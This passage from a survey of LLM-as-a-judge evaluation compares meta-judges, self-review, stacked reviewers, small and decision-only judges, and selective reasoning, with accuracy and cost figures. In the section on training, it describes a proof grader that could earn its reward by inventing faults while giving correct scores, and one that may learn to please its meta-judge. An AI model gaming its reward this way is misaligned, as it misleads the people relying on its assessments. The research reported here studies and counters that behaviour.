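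Even if the gains are real, they don't show that debate was worth the extra calls. When GLM-5.1 debated the much weaker Qwen3-4B, the pair's score rose from about 65% to 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0% on the same comparisons with one call per item.

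## Experiments with judges that review other judges

A meta-judge reviews verdicts that earlier judges have already given, usually with their reasons in view.

### What a meta-judge reads and returns

*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system. GPT-4o-mini compares two answers to a question and writes an explanation and a decision. A meta-judge then receives the question, both answers, the first judge's instructions and output, and a rubric for grading judgments. The rubric has seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Accuracy and logical soundness each carry 20% of the weight, completeness and relevance 15% each, and fairness, clarity and impact 10% each. The system keeps the first judge's decision if the weighted score is above 4.5 and discards it otherwise.

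With these weights, a judgment with a doubtful verdict can be kept because its explanation is good. For example, a judgment that scores 3 for accuracy and 5 for everything else gets 4.6, which is high enough to keep it.

Other meta-judges return their own verdict. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one that picks the best of several verdicts and another that writes a new one.

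### The 15-point gain on JudgeBench

Li and colleagues tested their filter on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts about 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. They measured precision, the share of kept verdicts that were correct.

| Arrangement | Precision |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's verdicts without review | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini reviews its own verdicts, one-sentence rubric | 68.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviews them, detailed rubric | 70.2% |
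| Two meta-judges discuss their scores | 72.6% |
| Two meta-judges, average score | 75.6% |
| Two meta-judges, majority vote | 77.3% |

The paper's main results are gains of 15.6 points over the unreviewed verdicts and 8.4 points over a single meta-judge, GPT-4o-mini reviewing itself. The gain over the best single meta-judge, Claude, is 7.1 points. Discussion did worse than independent scoring and costs twice as much.

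The abstract mentions three meta-judges, but these results come from two, GPT-4o-mini and Claude. With only two, the majority vote keeps a verdict only if both score it above 4.5. Some of the extra precision may come from discarding more verdicts.

Li and colleagues don't report how many verdicts the vote kept, but their percentages imply a maximum. GPT-4o-mini was right on 96 of the 154 knowledge questions. The vote's precision on these was 79.07%, which fits only 43 kept verdicts (34 right), 86 (68 right) or 129 (102 right). Only 96 verdicts were right, which rules out the last option, so the vote kept at most 86. The same reasoning for the other subjects gives an overall maximum of 234 kept verdicts out of 350, with 181 of the 234 right. The vote therefore discarded at least a third of the verdicts, including at least 35 of the 216 right ones.

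The experiment lacks two baselines. The first is to run GPT-4o-mini three times and keep only the items on which all three runs agree. This would have taken the same number of calls as one judge and two meta-judges, and it might also have raised precision, since Kohli's nine-judge panel was right far more often when it was unanimous. The second is to use Claude as the only judge, which would add no calls because Claude already reads every item as a meta-judge.

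The same gap affects a test in which GPT-4o reviewed verdicts from a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Precision rose from 50.3% to 67.8%. Llama's verdicts were no better than chance, so the improvement probably reflects GPT-4o's own ability to judge the answers. GPT-4o alone might have done as well while returning a verdict on every item.

### What happens to the discarded items

Suppose a judge is right on 620 of 1,000 items. A filter keeps 600 of its verdicts, of which 465 are right, so precision rises from 62% to 77.5%. But 400 items no longer have a verdict, and the final accuracy depends on how the evaluator handles them.

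| Treatment of the 400 items | Right verdicts out of 1,000 | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them without a verdict | 465 | none |
| Use the first judge's verdicts after all | 620 | none |
| Send them to GPT-6 Astra, if it is right on 75% | 765 | $4.87 |
| Pay people $1 each to label them, if they are right on 95% | 845 | $400 |

The third row uses GPT-6 Astra's average fee of $12.18 per 1,000 judgments, which is probably too low for discarded items. Even at that fee, the arrangement is cheaper than sending every item to GPT-6 Astra only if the first judge and the meta-judges together cost less than $7.31 per 1,000 items.

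Filtering out items can also distort comparisons between systems. If the filter mostly removes hard items, a leaderboard based on the remaining items will understate the advantage of a system that is good at hard ones.

Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, report both precision and the share of items kept. They tested MARCH, a published checking system, on pairs of programs in which only one was correct. For each program, one agent forms an opinion, a second turns it into a list of claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The program with more claims that pass this check wins. MARCH chose the correct program in only 20.7% of comparisons, because its questions were usually the same for both programs and the result was a tie.

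Withholding a verdict whenever the questions were identical raised accuracy on the remaining comparisons to 36.9%. But only 50.6% of the comparisons remained, so the system was right on 18.7% of all comparisons, slightly fewer than before. When asked directly which program was correct, the same model was right on 73.4% of all comparisons, with far fewer calls.

Results are easier to interpret when accuracy and the share of pairs with a verdict both rise. In *Rehearse* (2026), judges predict which changes to an AI research project will work, and a verdict counts only if it stays the same when the answer order is swapped. Giving the judges notes on earlier attempts raised accuracy on the counted verdicts from 77.6% to 81.0% and the share of pairs with a counted verdict from 85% to 90%. The judges were therefore right on about 73% of all pairs, up from 66%.

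### Choosing a verdict or writing a new one

Ma and colleagues tested whether review makes verdicts less sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one answer, told the judges that most people preferred one, or asked the judges to reason about the task first. They counted how many verdicts stayed the same. The table averages their results for three meta-judges on two datasets, with four judges supplying the initial verdicts.

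| Change to the prompt | Single judge | Meta-judge picks a verdict | Meta-judge writes a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| One answer padded | 74.4% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Majority opinion stated | 74.6% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| Reasoning requested first | 85.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |

Review slightly reduced position bias and barely reduced the other biases. In the best-known result, a rise from 79.3% to 85.4%, GPT-4o-mini wrote new verdicts after an order swap on one dataset. Across all arrangements, including those with only two or three initial judges, Ma and colleagues found a small but statistically significant drop in consistency compared with a single judge.

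These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. The experiment did not compare four judges and a meta-judge with five runs of one judge, which would take the same number of calls. It also did not include the ordinary order swap, which needs only two calls. When the researchers added a judge they had modified to ignore answer order, the meta-judges did not favor its verdicts.

A program can sometimes do most of a meta-judge's work. Wang and colleagues had panels of jurors look for faulty steps in mathematical solutions, and compared a moderated discussion with pooling every fault that any juror reported. Discussion was more accurate for four of the six panels and less accurate for two. They attribute most of the gain to the independent first readings. However, a pooled list can contain duplicates and contradictions, so an extra model call to produce a readable report may still be worthwhile.

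*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) compares a selector with a majority vote, though the selector chooses a web agent's next action rather than a verdict. Given five proposals at each step, the agent succeeded on 42.8% of tasks in one benchmark with the selector and 42.4% with the vote. On another benchmark, it succeeded on 27.4% with the selector and 20.2% with the vote. The two methods' token use differed by less than 10% on either benchmark. Letting ten selectors vote raised success to 44.6% and 30.7% but roughly doubled token use, and twenty selectors did worse than ten on both benchmarks.

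### When a judge reviews its own verdict

The cheapest form of review is to ask the same model to check its verdict and correct any errors. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested this with six models and three prompts on 534 labelled items. Performance fell for nearly all of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4o's average F1 fell by 0.01, and two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, had the largest drops.

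A drop of 0.01 on 534 items could be chance, but the consistent direction is less likely to be. The researchers didn't compare review with a second independent run. A second run would probably have changed little, since the verdicts agreed at least 95.5% of the time over five runs.

A simple calculation shows why good judges are hard to improve this way. Let *p* be the first judge's accuracy, *f* the share of its wrong verdicts that the reviewer fixes, and *b* the share of its right verdicts that the reviewer spoils. Accuracy after review is

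*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*,

so review helps only if (1 − *p*)*f* is greater than *pb*. If a judge is right 96% of the time and the reviewer spoils just 1% of its right verdicts, the reviewer has to fix 24% of the wrong ones to break even. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, it has to fix only 1.5%.

### Review with the same budget

A fair test gives the unreviewed judge as much compute as the reviewed one. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) shows why, although it did not test a reviewer. It compared a team of three agents that divided up the checks on a credit memo with a single agent that did all the checks three times. Counting a fault as found if any of the single agent's three runs flagged it gave a better balance between missed faults and false alarms than the team achieved, on both Claude models tested.

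*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) applies the same principle to a judge that works in stages. Three models graded 137 solutions to research-level number theory problems, labelling each written proof, and any accompanying code, as correct, partly correct or seriously flawed. Each model graded the solutions once directly and once with a basic grade and summaries prepared in earlier stages. Both runs had the same spending limit, and the cost of the summaries came out of the second run's budget. The table shows agreement with a human grader.

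| Judge | Written proofs, direct | Written proofs, staged | Code, direct | Code, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 73.7% | 71.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 59.1% | 55.5% | 48.3% | 58.3% |

Staging produced 33 more matching verdicts out of 360 for code, though a judge that called everything partly correct would have matched 54.2% of the time. It produced 12 fewer matching verdicts out of 411 for written proofs.

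In both cases, the earlier stages made the judges stricter. The share of code that they wrongly passed fell from 23.6% to 11.7%. The added strictness helped because the direct judges had been too lenient on 37.5% of the code and too strict on only 8.3%. On written proofs, the direct judges' errors were more evenly balanced. Added strictness reduced false passes from 7.1% to 4.9% but raised the share of correct proofs that the judges marked down from 28.4% to 35.8%.

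An evaluator who wants a stricter judge can first try changing the judge's instructions, which needs no extra stage. The study didn't test this approach or separate the effects of the summaries from those of the basic grade, and it relied on one human grader for each part of a solution.

### Is checking easier than judging?

The main argument for review is that checking a criticism takes less skill than finding one. A judge looking for an error in a long proof has to examine every step, while a meta-judge can go straight to the step that the judge named. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found this when training models to grade proofs, and reports that models also learned to review faults more easily than to find them. But the advantage applies only to faults that the first judge reports. To catch one that it missed, the meta-judge has to search the proof as well.

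*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 32 people and five sets of 64 exam questions. On the mathematics questions, people answering directly were right 66.3% of the time. Accuracy was 82.5% for those who first read two other people's solutions, and 90.6% for those who also read two reviews of the solutions.

Reaching that last figure takes five pieces of work: two solutions, two reviews and a final review. A majority vote among reviews with the same total effort scored 86.6%. Across the five subjects, the final review beat the best vote of equal effort by an average of 1.4 points, or less than one question in 64.

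AI reviewers had mixed results. On a harder set of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B was right 63.3% of the time when it answered directly, 61.7% when it reviewed solutions and 64.1% when it reviewed reviews. On English questions, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved from 52.3% when it answered directly to 64.8% when it reviewed reviews. Wen and colleagues conclude that current models have notable weaknesses in reviewing reviews.

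The second argument for review is that a judge's written reasons can expose its mistakes, as with GPT-4's faulty addition on the bookstore item. Such visible mistakes may be uncommon. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people read the reasons judges gave for wrong verdicts and tried to infer each verdict. The reasons pointed to the judge's wrong verdict in 87% of cases and to the correct one in only 2%. A meta-judge that checks only whether the reasons support the verdict will therefore miss most errors. To catch them, it has to compare the reasons with the item itself, which involves much of the work of judging the item again.

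A meta-judge may also make the same mistakes as the first judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 92 errors that one version of Jev made when judging medical answers. Three text-writing judges, which didn't see Jev's verdicts, gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. A reviewer built on one of these models would probably approve many of the errors, and seeing Jev's verdict could make that more likely.

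In their survey, Silva and colleagues call meta-judging a promising way to detect bias and faulty reasoning. But they conclude that stacking several layers of models has limited value, because the models share biases and mostly check whether a judgment is consistent rather than true. Work summarised in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) supports this conclusion. When a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, methods that detect errors by checking consistency do worse than chance, and models from different providers can make the same confident mistakes.

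### No natural top layer

A meta-judge can be wrong too, so an evaluator might add another judge to review it. The formula for a single review can be applied again for each added layer. Suppose every reviewer fixes 30% of the wrong verdicts it receives and spoils 5% of the right ones. If the first judge is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 82.0% after one review, 83.3% after two and 84.1% after three. More layers bring it closer to *f*/(*f* + *b*), or 85.7%, but never above that. If the first judge is right 90% of the time, the first review lowers accuracy to 88.5%, and further reviews lower it towards the same limit.

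In practice, later layers are likely to help less than in this calculation. It assumes that each reviewer has the same chance of fixing an error, but errors that survive one review are likely to be ones that similar models also miss.

The experiments with higher layers are discouraging. When Li and colleagues added a model to summarise their two meta-judges' discussion, precision fell from 72.6% to 65.4%. In Wen and colleagues' tests, a third level of review helped when people reviewed one another. But when people reviewed an AI's work, the third level lowered their accuracy on mathematics from 70.3% to 65.6% with the larger model.

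Another AI layer can't establish whether the stack works, because estimating *f* and *b* requires reference labels.

### Paying for review during training

An evaluator can use review to train a better judge, which avoids the need to review every item. An early example is *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024), which Silva and colleagues summarise. One model, Llama 3 8B, wrote answers, judged them and then acted as a meta-judge by comparing pairs of its own judgments. The preferred judgments became training data for its next version. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, and it did better than a similar method without the meta-judge. The gains slowed in later rounds, partly because the meta-judge still had position bias.

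Shao and colleagues rewarded their proof grader for matching experts' scores, so it could earn the reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. To correct this, they trained a meta-judge to check whether the faults were real and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average rating of the grader's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained equally accurate. Because the same meta-judge supplied both the reward and the ratings, some of the improvement may come from the grader learning to produce explanations that this meta-judge rates highly, rather than better ones.

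They also used review to label new proofs for training. The system graded each proof several times, and a majority of meta-reviews had to confirm any faults it found. It discarded unresolved proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, it replaced human labelling entirely. Discarding a proof does little harm in training because the model can generate another, but an evaluation may need a verdict on every item.

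## Experiments with smaller judges and shorter reasoning

An evaluator can make a single layer cheaper instead of adding more layers, by using a smaller or more specialised judge or one that generates less text. The savings can be very large. The loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing to nearly 30 points, depending mostly on how much the judge has to work out for itself.

### Four kinds of cheap judge

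Small general models judge the same way large ones do, by generating text that a program searches for a score or a word such as "correct". Models with a few billion parameters can run on a single graphics card, so an evaluator who owns such a card pays no fee per token.

Developers also train small models specifically to judge. Kim and colleagues built an early example, Prometheus 2 (2024), by teaching open models to grade answers against a rubric the user supplies. More recent ones generate far less text. Li and colleagues describe two from 2026 in their study of Jev. Luna-2 is a small language model that has a separate trained component for each quality it measures and gives its verdict as a single token. BERT-as-a-Judge is a classifier that takes a question, an answer and a reference answer.

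A reward model returns a number. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores each answer separately and the higher-scoring answer wins, while the older PairRM compares two answers directly. Neither takes a rubric as input, so an evaluator can't give it new criteria.

Jev and a competitor, Perplexity's Decider, are decision-only judges, which return only probabilities. Both can choose between labels, answer yes/no questions and give ratings on a scale. For a rating, the verdict is the average level, weighted by probability and rounded. If levels 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 4.1 and the verdict is 4. Decision-only judges don't have to be small, since the Decider is a version of Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. The format also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Li and colleagues found that two open models called Laya, which use a similar format, were near chance at choosing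 the better of two answers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) estimates that a text-writing model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as these specialised alternatives. This rough range covers many kinds of software decision, but researchers have measured similar ratios for judges.

### Small judges that have the correct answer

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 general-purpose models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Two models, one of them also a judge, each answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each judge marked all 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect. Thirteen of the judges did this twice, once with a limit of 10 output tokens and once with a limit of 8,192, which left room for reasoning. The table shows six of them.

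| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.55% | 87.17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 89.51% | 87.93% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.22% | 87.61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 87.56% | 87.81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 77.45% | 86.62% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 43.15% | 65.53% |

Phi-4's 89.55% was the best result at either limit. A judge that called every answer correct would have scored about 68%. However, the prompt gives every judge the correct answer and tells it to compare final answers and ignore the reasoning. The experiment therefore tests whether a small model can tell if two answers match, which is much easier than working out which answer is right. A program made the same comparison to produce the reference labels, so an evaluator doesn't need a judge on these benchmarks. The result is useful for tasks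 where a correct answer exists but people and models phrase it in too many ways for a program to match.

The best judges may be more accurate than their scores suggest. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, the five best judges all scored between 87.8% and 88.0%. The judges only had to compare one letter with another, which they should not all get wrong on one item in eight, so the program that made the labels probably mislabeled some items.

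A judge can have a good average score but be accurate in only a narrow range of subjects. With 10 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 95.9% of mathematics items but only 58.7% of general ones. An evaluator who had checked it only on mathematics would have missed its low accuracy on general items.

Small judges can also be sensitive to the wording of their instructions. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to grade like a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%. Across six such instructions, Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed between 89.3% and 89.4%. More reasoning did not make the weaker judges less sensitive. An instruction to be highly critical lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 1.4 points with 10 tokens and by 11.9 points with 8,192.

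The judges ranked differently when they scored open-ended text. Laddha and colleagues had all 16 judges rate 80 MT-Bench conversations on a scale of 1 to 5, this time without a reference answer. Phi-4 came ninth, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.21 with the comparison scores. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version that always reasons before answering, came first with 0.57.

However, the comparison scores for the conversations came from two much larger models, not from people. On 1,600 summaries rated by human experts, Phi-4 came first, with a correlation of 0.52. Its ninth place on the conversations therefore shows that skill at matching answers doesn't predict agreement with large models about conversations. It is unknown whether Phi-4 would also rank ninth if people had scored the conversations.

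### Jev against stronger judges

Li and colleagues compared Jev with 16 other judges, mostly without giving them a reference answer. The table shows accuracy for six of the 17.

| Judge | Ordinary comparisons (RewardBench) | Difficult comparisons (JudgeBench) | Fact checks against evidence (HaluEval) | Final answers against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 92.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
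| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% | 86.1% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 76.0% | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% | 96.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 94.0% | 71.1% | – | – |

Over the 4,850 items in the first three columns, Jev was 1.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, at 1/277 of the fee. The gap is this small because 3,000 of the items are fact checks, on which the two judges are close. If the three benchmarks had equal weight, the gap would be 5.2 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra over the same items, at half the fee.

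Li and colleagues also grouped the items, together with others from the RM-Bench benchmark, by the skill they require. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra when the evidence for a verdict was in the text, as with chat quality, refusals of harmful requests and fact checks. It trailed by much more on tasks where the judge had to derive a result: 7.0 points on expert knowledge, 12.9 on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles, where it was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

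Within coding, the gap between the two judges varied with the type of problem. Both scored 99–100% on RewardBench comparisons in which the bug is visible in the text, but Jev trailed by 21.4 points on LiveCodeBench problems, where the judge has to trace what a program does.

Jev was also easier to mislead with style. Its accuracy fell from 85.4% when both answers were written in the same style to 76.6% when the wrong one was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, Skywork did worse than either, at 70.6%.

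Errors in the benchmark labels don't explain the gap. In a sample of 990 items, one member of the team checked those that either judge had got wrong, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. The two judges disagreed on 69 JudgeBench items, and the checker sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of them and with Jev on one. On the RewardBench part of the sample, Jev scored 3 points lower than GPT-6 Astra by this check, so the tie at 92.5% in the table may slightly overstate Jev's relative accuracy.

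On some tasks, paying for a more expensive judge does little to improve accuracy. Li and colleagues asked Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether each of 200 general responses contained false claims, without giving them a source to check against. Each judge agreed with the human labels only 53.5% to 56.0% of the time, although their average confidence was above 90%.

### Decision-only judges on rubrics

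*JEV-as-a-Judge* compares Jev mainly with expensive models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares Jev and the Decider with three cheap text-writing judges, on 5,003 criteria that people had also graded. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict. Each judge chose from a list of labels, and the text-writing judges graded one criterion at a time. The last column shows how often one human rater agreed with the others.

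| Material | Jev | Decider | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% | – |
| Medical chatbot replies | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% | – |
| English learners' essays | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 51.4% |
| Single chat turns | 56.2% | 50.1% | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
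| Whole dialogues | 48.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 56.9% | 46.9% | 64.9% |
| Assistant replies | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% | – |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 68.7% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 55.4% |
| Replies in chats about topics | 62.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Replies in chats between personas | 56.4% | 57.8% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 72.6% |

Each decision-only judge was compared 27 times here, three times on each dataset. Jev was significantly more accurate in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. Eight showed that the two judges were within five points of each other, and 11 were inconclusive. The Decider was significantly better in eight comparisons and worse in five. An inconclusive result is weak support for replacing one judge with another, since there may still be a real difference between them. For example, Gemini's 4.4-point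 lead over Jev on single chat turns was not significant.

The price difference is much clearer. The text-writing judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev and 18 to 357 times as much as the Decider, whether they read the criteria separately or together. Jev graded the whole set for about six cents. Even Luna's $1.84 is trivial for one evaluation of this size, so the ratio matters mainly to people who run millions of judgments.

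Matching another cheap judge is also a low standard on some of this material. On the assistant replies, always giving the same rating agrees with the human label 60.0% of the time, and only the Decider did better. On the essays, Jev and all three text-writing judges gave lower ratings than people did, while the Decider agreed with people almost as well as human raters agreed with each other.

How the evaluator poses the question can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Jev rated single chat turns on a scale instead of choosing a label, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 66.7%. For the Decider, the same change lowered accuracy on assistant replies from 63.1% to 55.3%. The two formats cost the same, but an evaluator needs labeled data to find out which one works.

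### When reasoning repays its tokens

Jev and GPT-6 Astra are different models, so comparing them does not isolate the value of reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated it by using three Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. Each model judged the same comparisons both ways, without a reference answer. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. In safety and general knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

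The example cases suggest why. Reasoning helped when a verdict required checking intermediate steps, was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

On three datasets, Qwen3-4B used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens with reasoning as without. The fee rises by a smaller factor because the judge reads the same input either way. Suppose the input is 850 tokens, a verdict without reasoning takes 100 tokens, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Multiplying the output by 3.4 then multiplies the fee by 1.9, and multiplying it by 11.2 multiplies the fee by 4.8.

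Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared reasoning with other ways to use extra computation. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B on RewardBench, whose reasoning category consists of mathematics and code. Computation is shown relative to a plain verdict and includes reading the input.

| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
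|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Three runs combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3 |
| Rubric added | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Reference answer added | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.2–1.6 |
| Judge reasons first | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5–2.5 |

By these figures, each additional correct verdict gained through reasoning takes the resources of about 5 plain verdicts on hard chat, 8 on mathematics and code, 14 on safety and 48 on ordinary chat. On safety, a rubric improves accuracy more than reasoning does, and each additional correct verdict takes the resources of about 2 plain verdicts. Jayarao and colleagues think this is because safety judgments depend on specific policies, which a rubric can state. In every category, combining three runs gained little accuracy for the resources it used.

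The gain on hard chat comparisons qualifies the finding that reasoning helps mainly in mathematics and code. Zhang and colleagues grouped easy and hard chat comparisons together, which may have hidden a benefit on the hard ones.

### Why quick verdicts won on mathematics

Laddha and colleagues seem to contradict both studies. On mathematics, 8 of their 13 judges were more accurate with 10 tokens than with 8,192. The conflict appears even within one model, Qwen3-4B. Reasoning raised its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics and code from 77.1% to 96.1%, but in Laddha and colleagues' experiment, reasoning lowered its accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems, from 97.7% to 91.6%.

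The reference answer is the most obvious explanation. Reasoning helps a judge solve a problem or check the steps, but a judge that already has the correct answer only has to compare it with the student's, and reasoning gives it more chances to make a mistake. Laddha and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-3B reasoned at length, it often followed a student's plausible steps to a wrong conclusion, even though the prompt told it to ignore those steps.

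Jayarao and colleagues' table allows a partial test. If the reference were the whole explanation, giving one to a judge that delivers its verdict without reasoning should provide most of the benefit of reasoning. On mathematics and code, adding a reference raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 8.6 points, 45% of the 19 points that reasoning added. It closed 41% of the gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and none of it for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

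This test probably understates the effect, because some of the references, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, may be wrong, and because the judge still had to choose between two full answers instead of matching one final result. Jev's results fit the explanation better. It trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14.6 points on JudgeBench but by only 2.7 when both had a reference, though the second task was also easier in other ways. A decisive experiment would run the same judge on the same items with and without a reference, and with and without reasoning. None of these studies reports all four combinations.

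Laddha and colleagues' detailed results suggest that the pattern depends partly on the model's ability, although they attribute it to the task instead. On mathematics, all seven judges with more than 3 billion parameters did better with the quick verdict, while five of the six smaller ones did better with reasoning. The weakest models may need to reason even to compare two answers.

Having a reference doesn't always make reasoning unnecessary. On the general tasks, 8 of the 13 judges did better with reasoning even though they had the correct answer. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Laddha and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the judge resolve the pronoun, but the judge already has the answer, so the difficulty may be matching answers written in different forms.

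An evaluator who has trustworthy reference answers should therefore try a short verdict first, at least with a judge of about 4 billion parameters or more. Writing references just so the judge can skip reasoning is less attractive, because Jayarao and colleagues' computation figures appear to leave out the work Claude did to write the references.

### Turning reasoning on for some items

If reasoning helps only with some items, the evaluator can use it only for those. In Zhang and colleagues' system, RACER, a small network uses a numerical summary of the question and both answers to determine whether the judge should reason. Unlike a cascade, RACER makes this choice before the judge returns a verdict.

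The simplest version chooses the rule that gets the most verdicts right while keeping the average cost within a budget *C*. RACER adds protection against a change in the mix of items. Let *r* be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and let *c* be the cost of a verdict. RACER looks for the rule that maximises

the lowest average of *r* over all plausible mixes,

subject to

the highest average of *c* over all plausible mixes ≤ *C*.

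A mix is plausible if it lies within a set statistical distance of the training data. The system approximates the worst mix by giving hard items more weight. Each item's weight in the accuracy term is proportional to exp((*r̄* − *r*)/τ), where *r̄* is the average of *r* and τ controls the strength of the protection. With τ = 1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their main tests, a wrong verdict counts *e* (about 2.7) times as much as a right one. The cost term gives expensive items extra weight in the same way.

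On items similar to its training data, RACER matched or beat a judge that always reasons, and did so at roughly half the cost. Zhang and colleagues then compared RACER with three earlier routing methods on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, with a budget of four times the cost of a plain verdict. RACER was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best of the others. Part of that lead may come from spending more, since with the 8-billion-parameter judge RACER used 3.9 times the cost of a plain verdict and the next-best method used 3.4 times. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, both used 3.4 times, and RACER still led by 1.1 points.

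Zhang and colleagues tested the protection against high costs separately. They trained the system on safety items, where reasoning multiplied the tokens by 3.4, and then applied it to a dataset where reasoning multiplied them by 4.7. The version with cost protection stayed within budget but was less accurate than the others. The team switched this protection off for the three benchmarks, so those results don't show whether both kinds of protection work well together.

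A simpler approach is to prompt the judge to decide whether to reason. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, the model selected reasoning for nearly every item, so this used about as much computation as always reasoning.

### Fixed costs and changed tasks

RACER's training set had 40,000 labelled comparisons, and the judge had to give two verdicts on each, one with reasoning and one without. The labels came from public datasets. An evaluator with an unusual task would have to collect new labels, as would anyone training a specialised judge.

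Whether training a judge saves money depends on which judge it replaces. Suppose an evaluator spends $1,000 on 1,000 human labels and the trained judge then costs nothing to run, which is a generous assumption. If it replaces GPT-6 Astra at $12.18 per 1,000 judgments, it pays for itself after about 82,000 judgments. If it replaces GPT-4.1 mini, it needs 2.6 million, and if it replaces Jev, almost 23 million. Cheap general judges have weakened the financial case for training one, and the better reason now is to improve accuracy on a task that they handle badly.

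Even an untrained judge needs validation. With 100 labelled items, the 95% margin of error for a judge that is right 90% of the time is about 6 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a gap as large as Jev's on logic puzzles, but not one as small as its 1.7-point overall gap.

Adjusting confidence with small samples is also risky. Li and colleagues rescaled Jev's probabilities using a few dozen labelled items from each of three benchmarks, then measured the error on new items from the same benchmark. The error fell from 0.496 to 0.304 on the fact checks but rose from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench and from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench.

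How much work an evaluator has to repeat for a new task depends on the type of judge. A general model or a decision-only judge needs only new instructions. Luna-2 needs another trained component for each new quality it evaluates, and a reward model needs retraining if the criteria for a good answer change. All of them need new validation, because performance on one task may not predict performance on the next. Skywork was more accurate than GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench but trailed it by 22 points on JudgeBench, even though the judge chooses the better of two answers in both benchmarks.

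## Experiments with cascades

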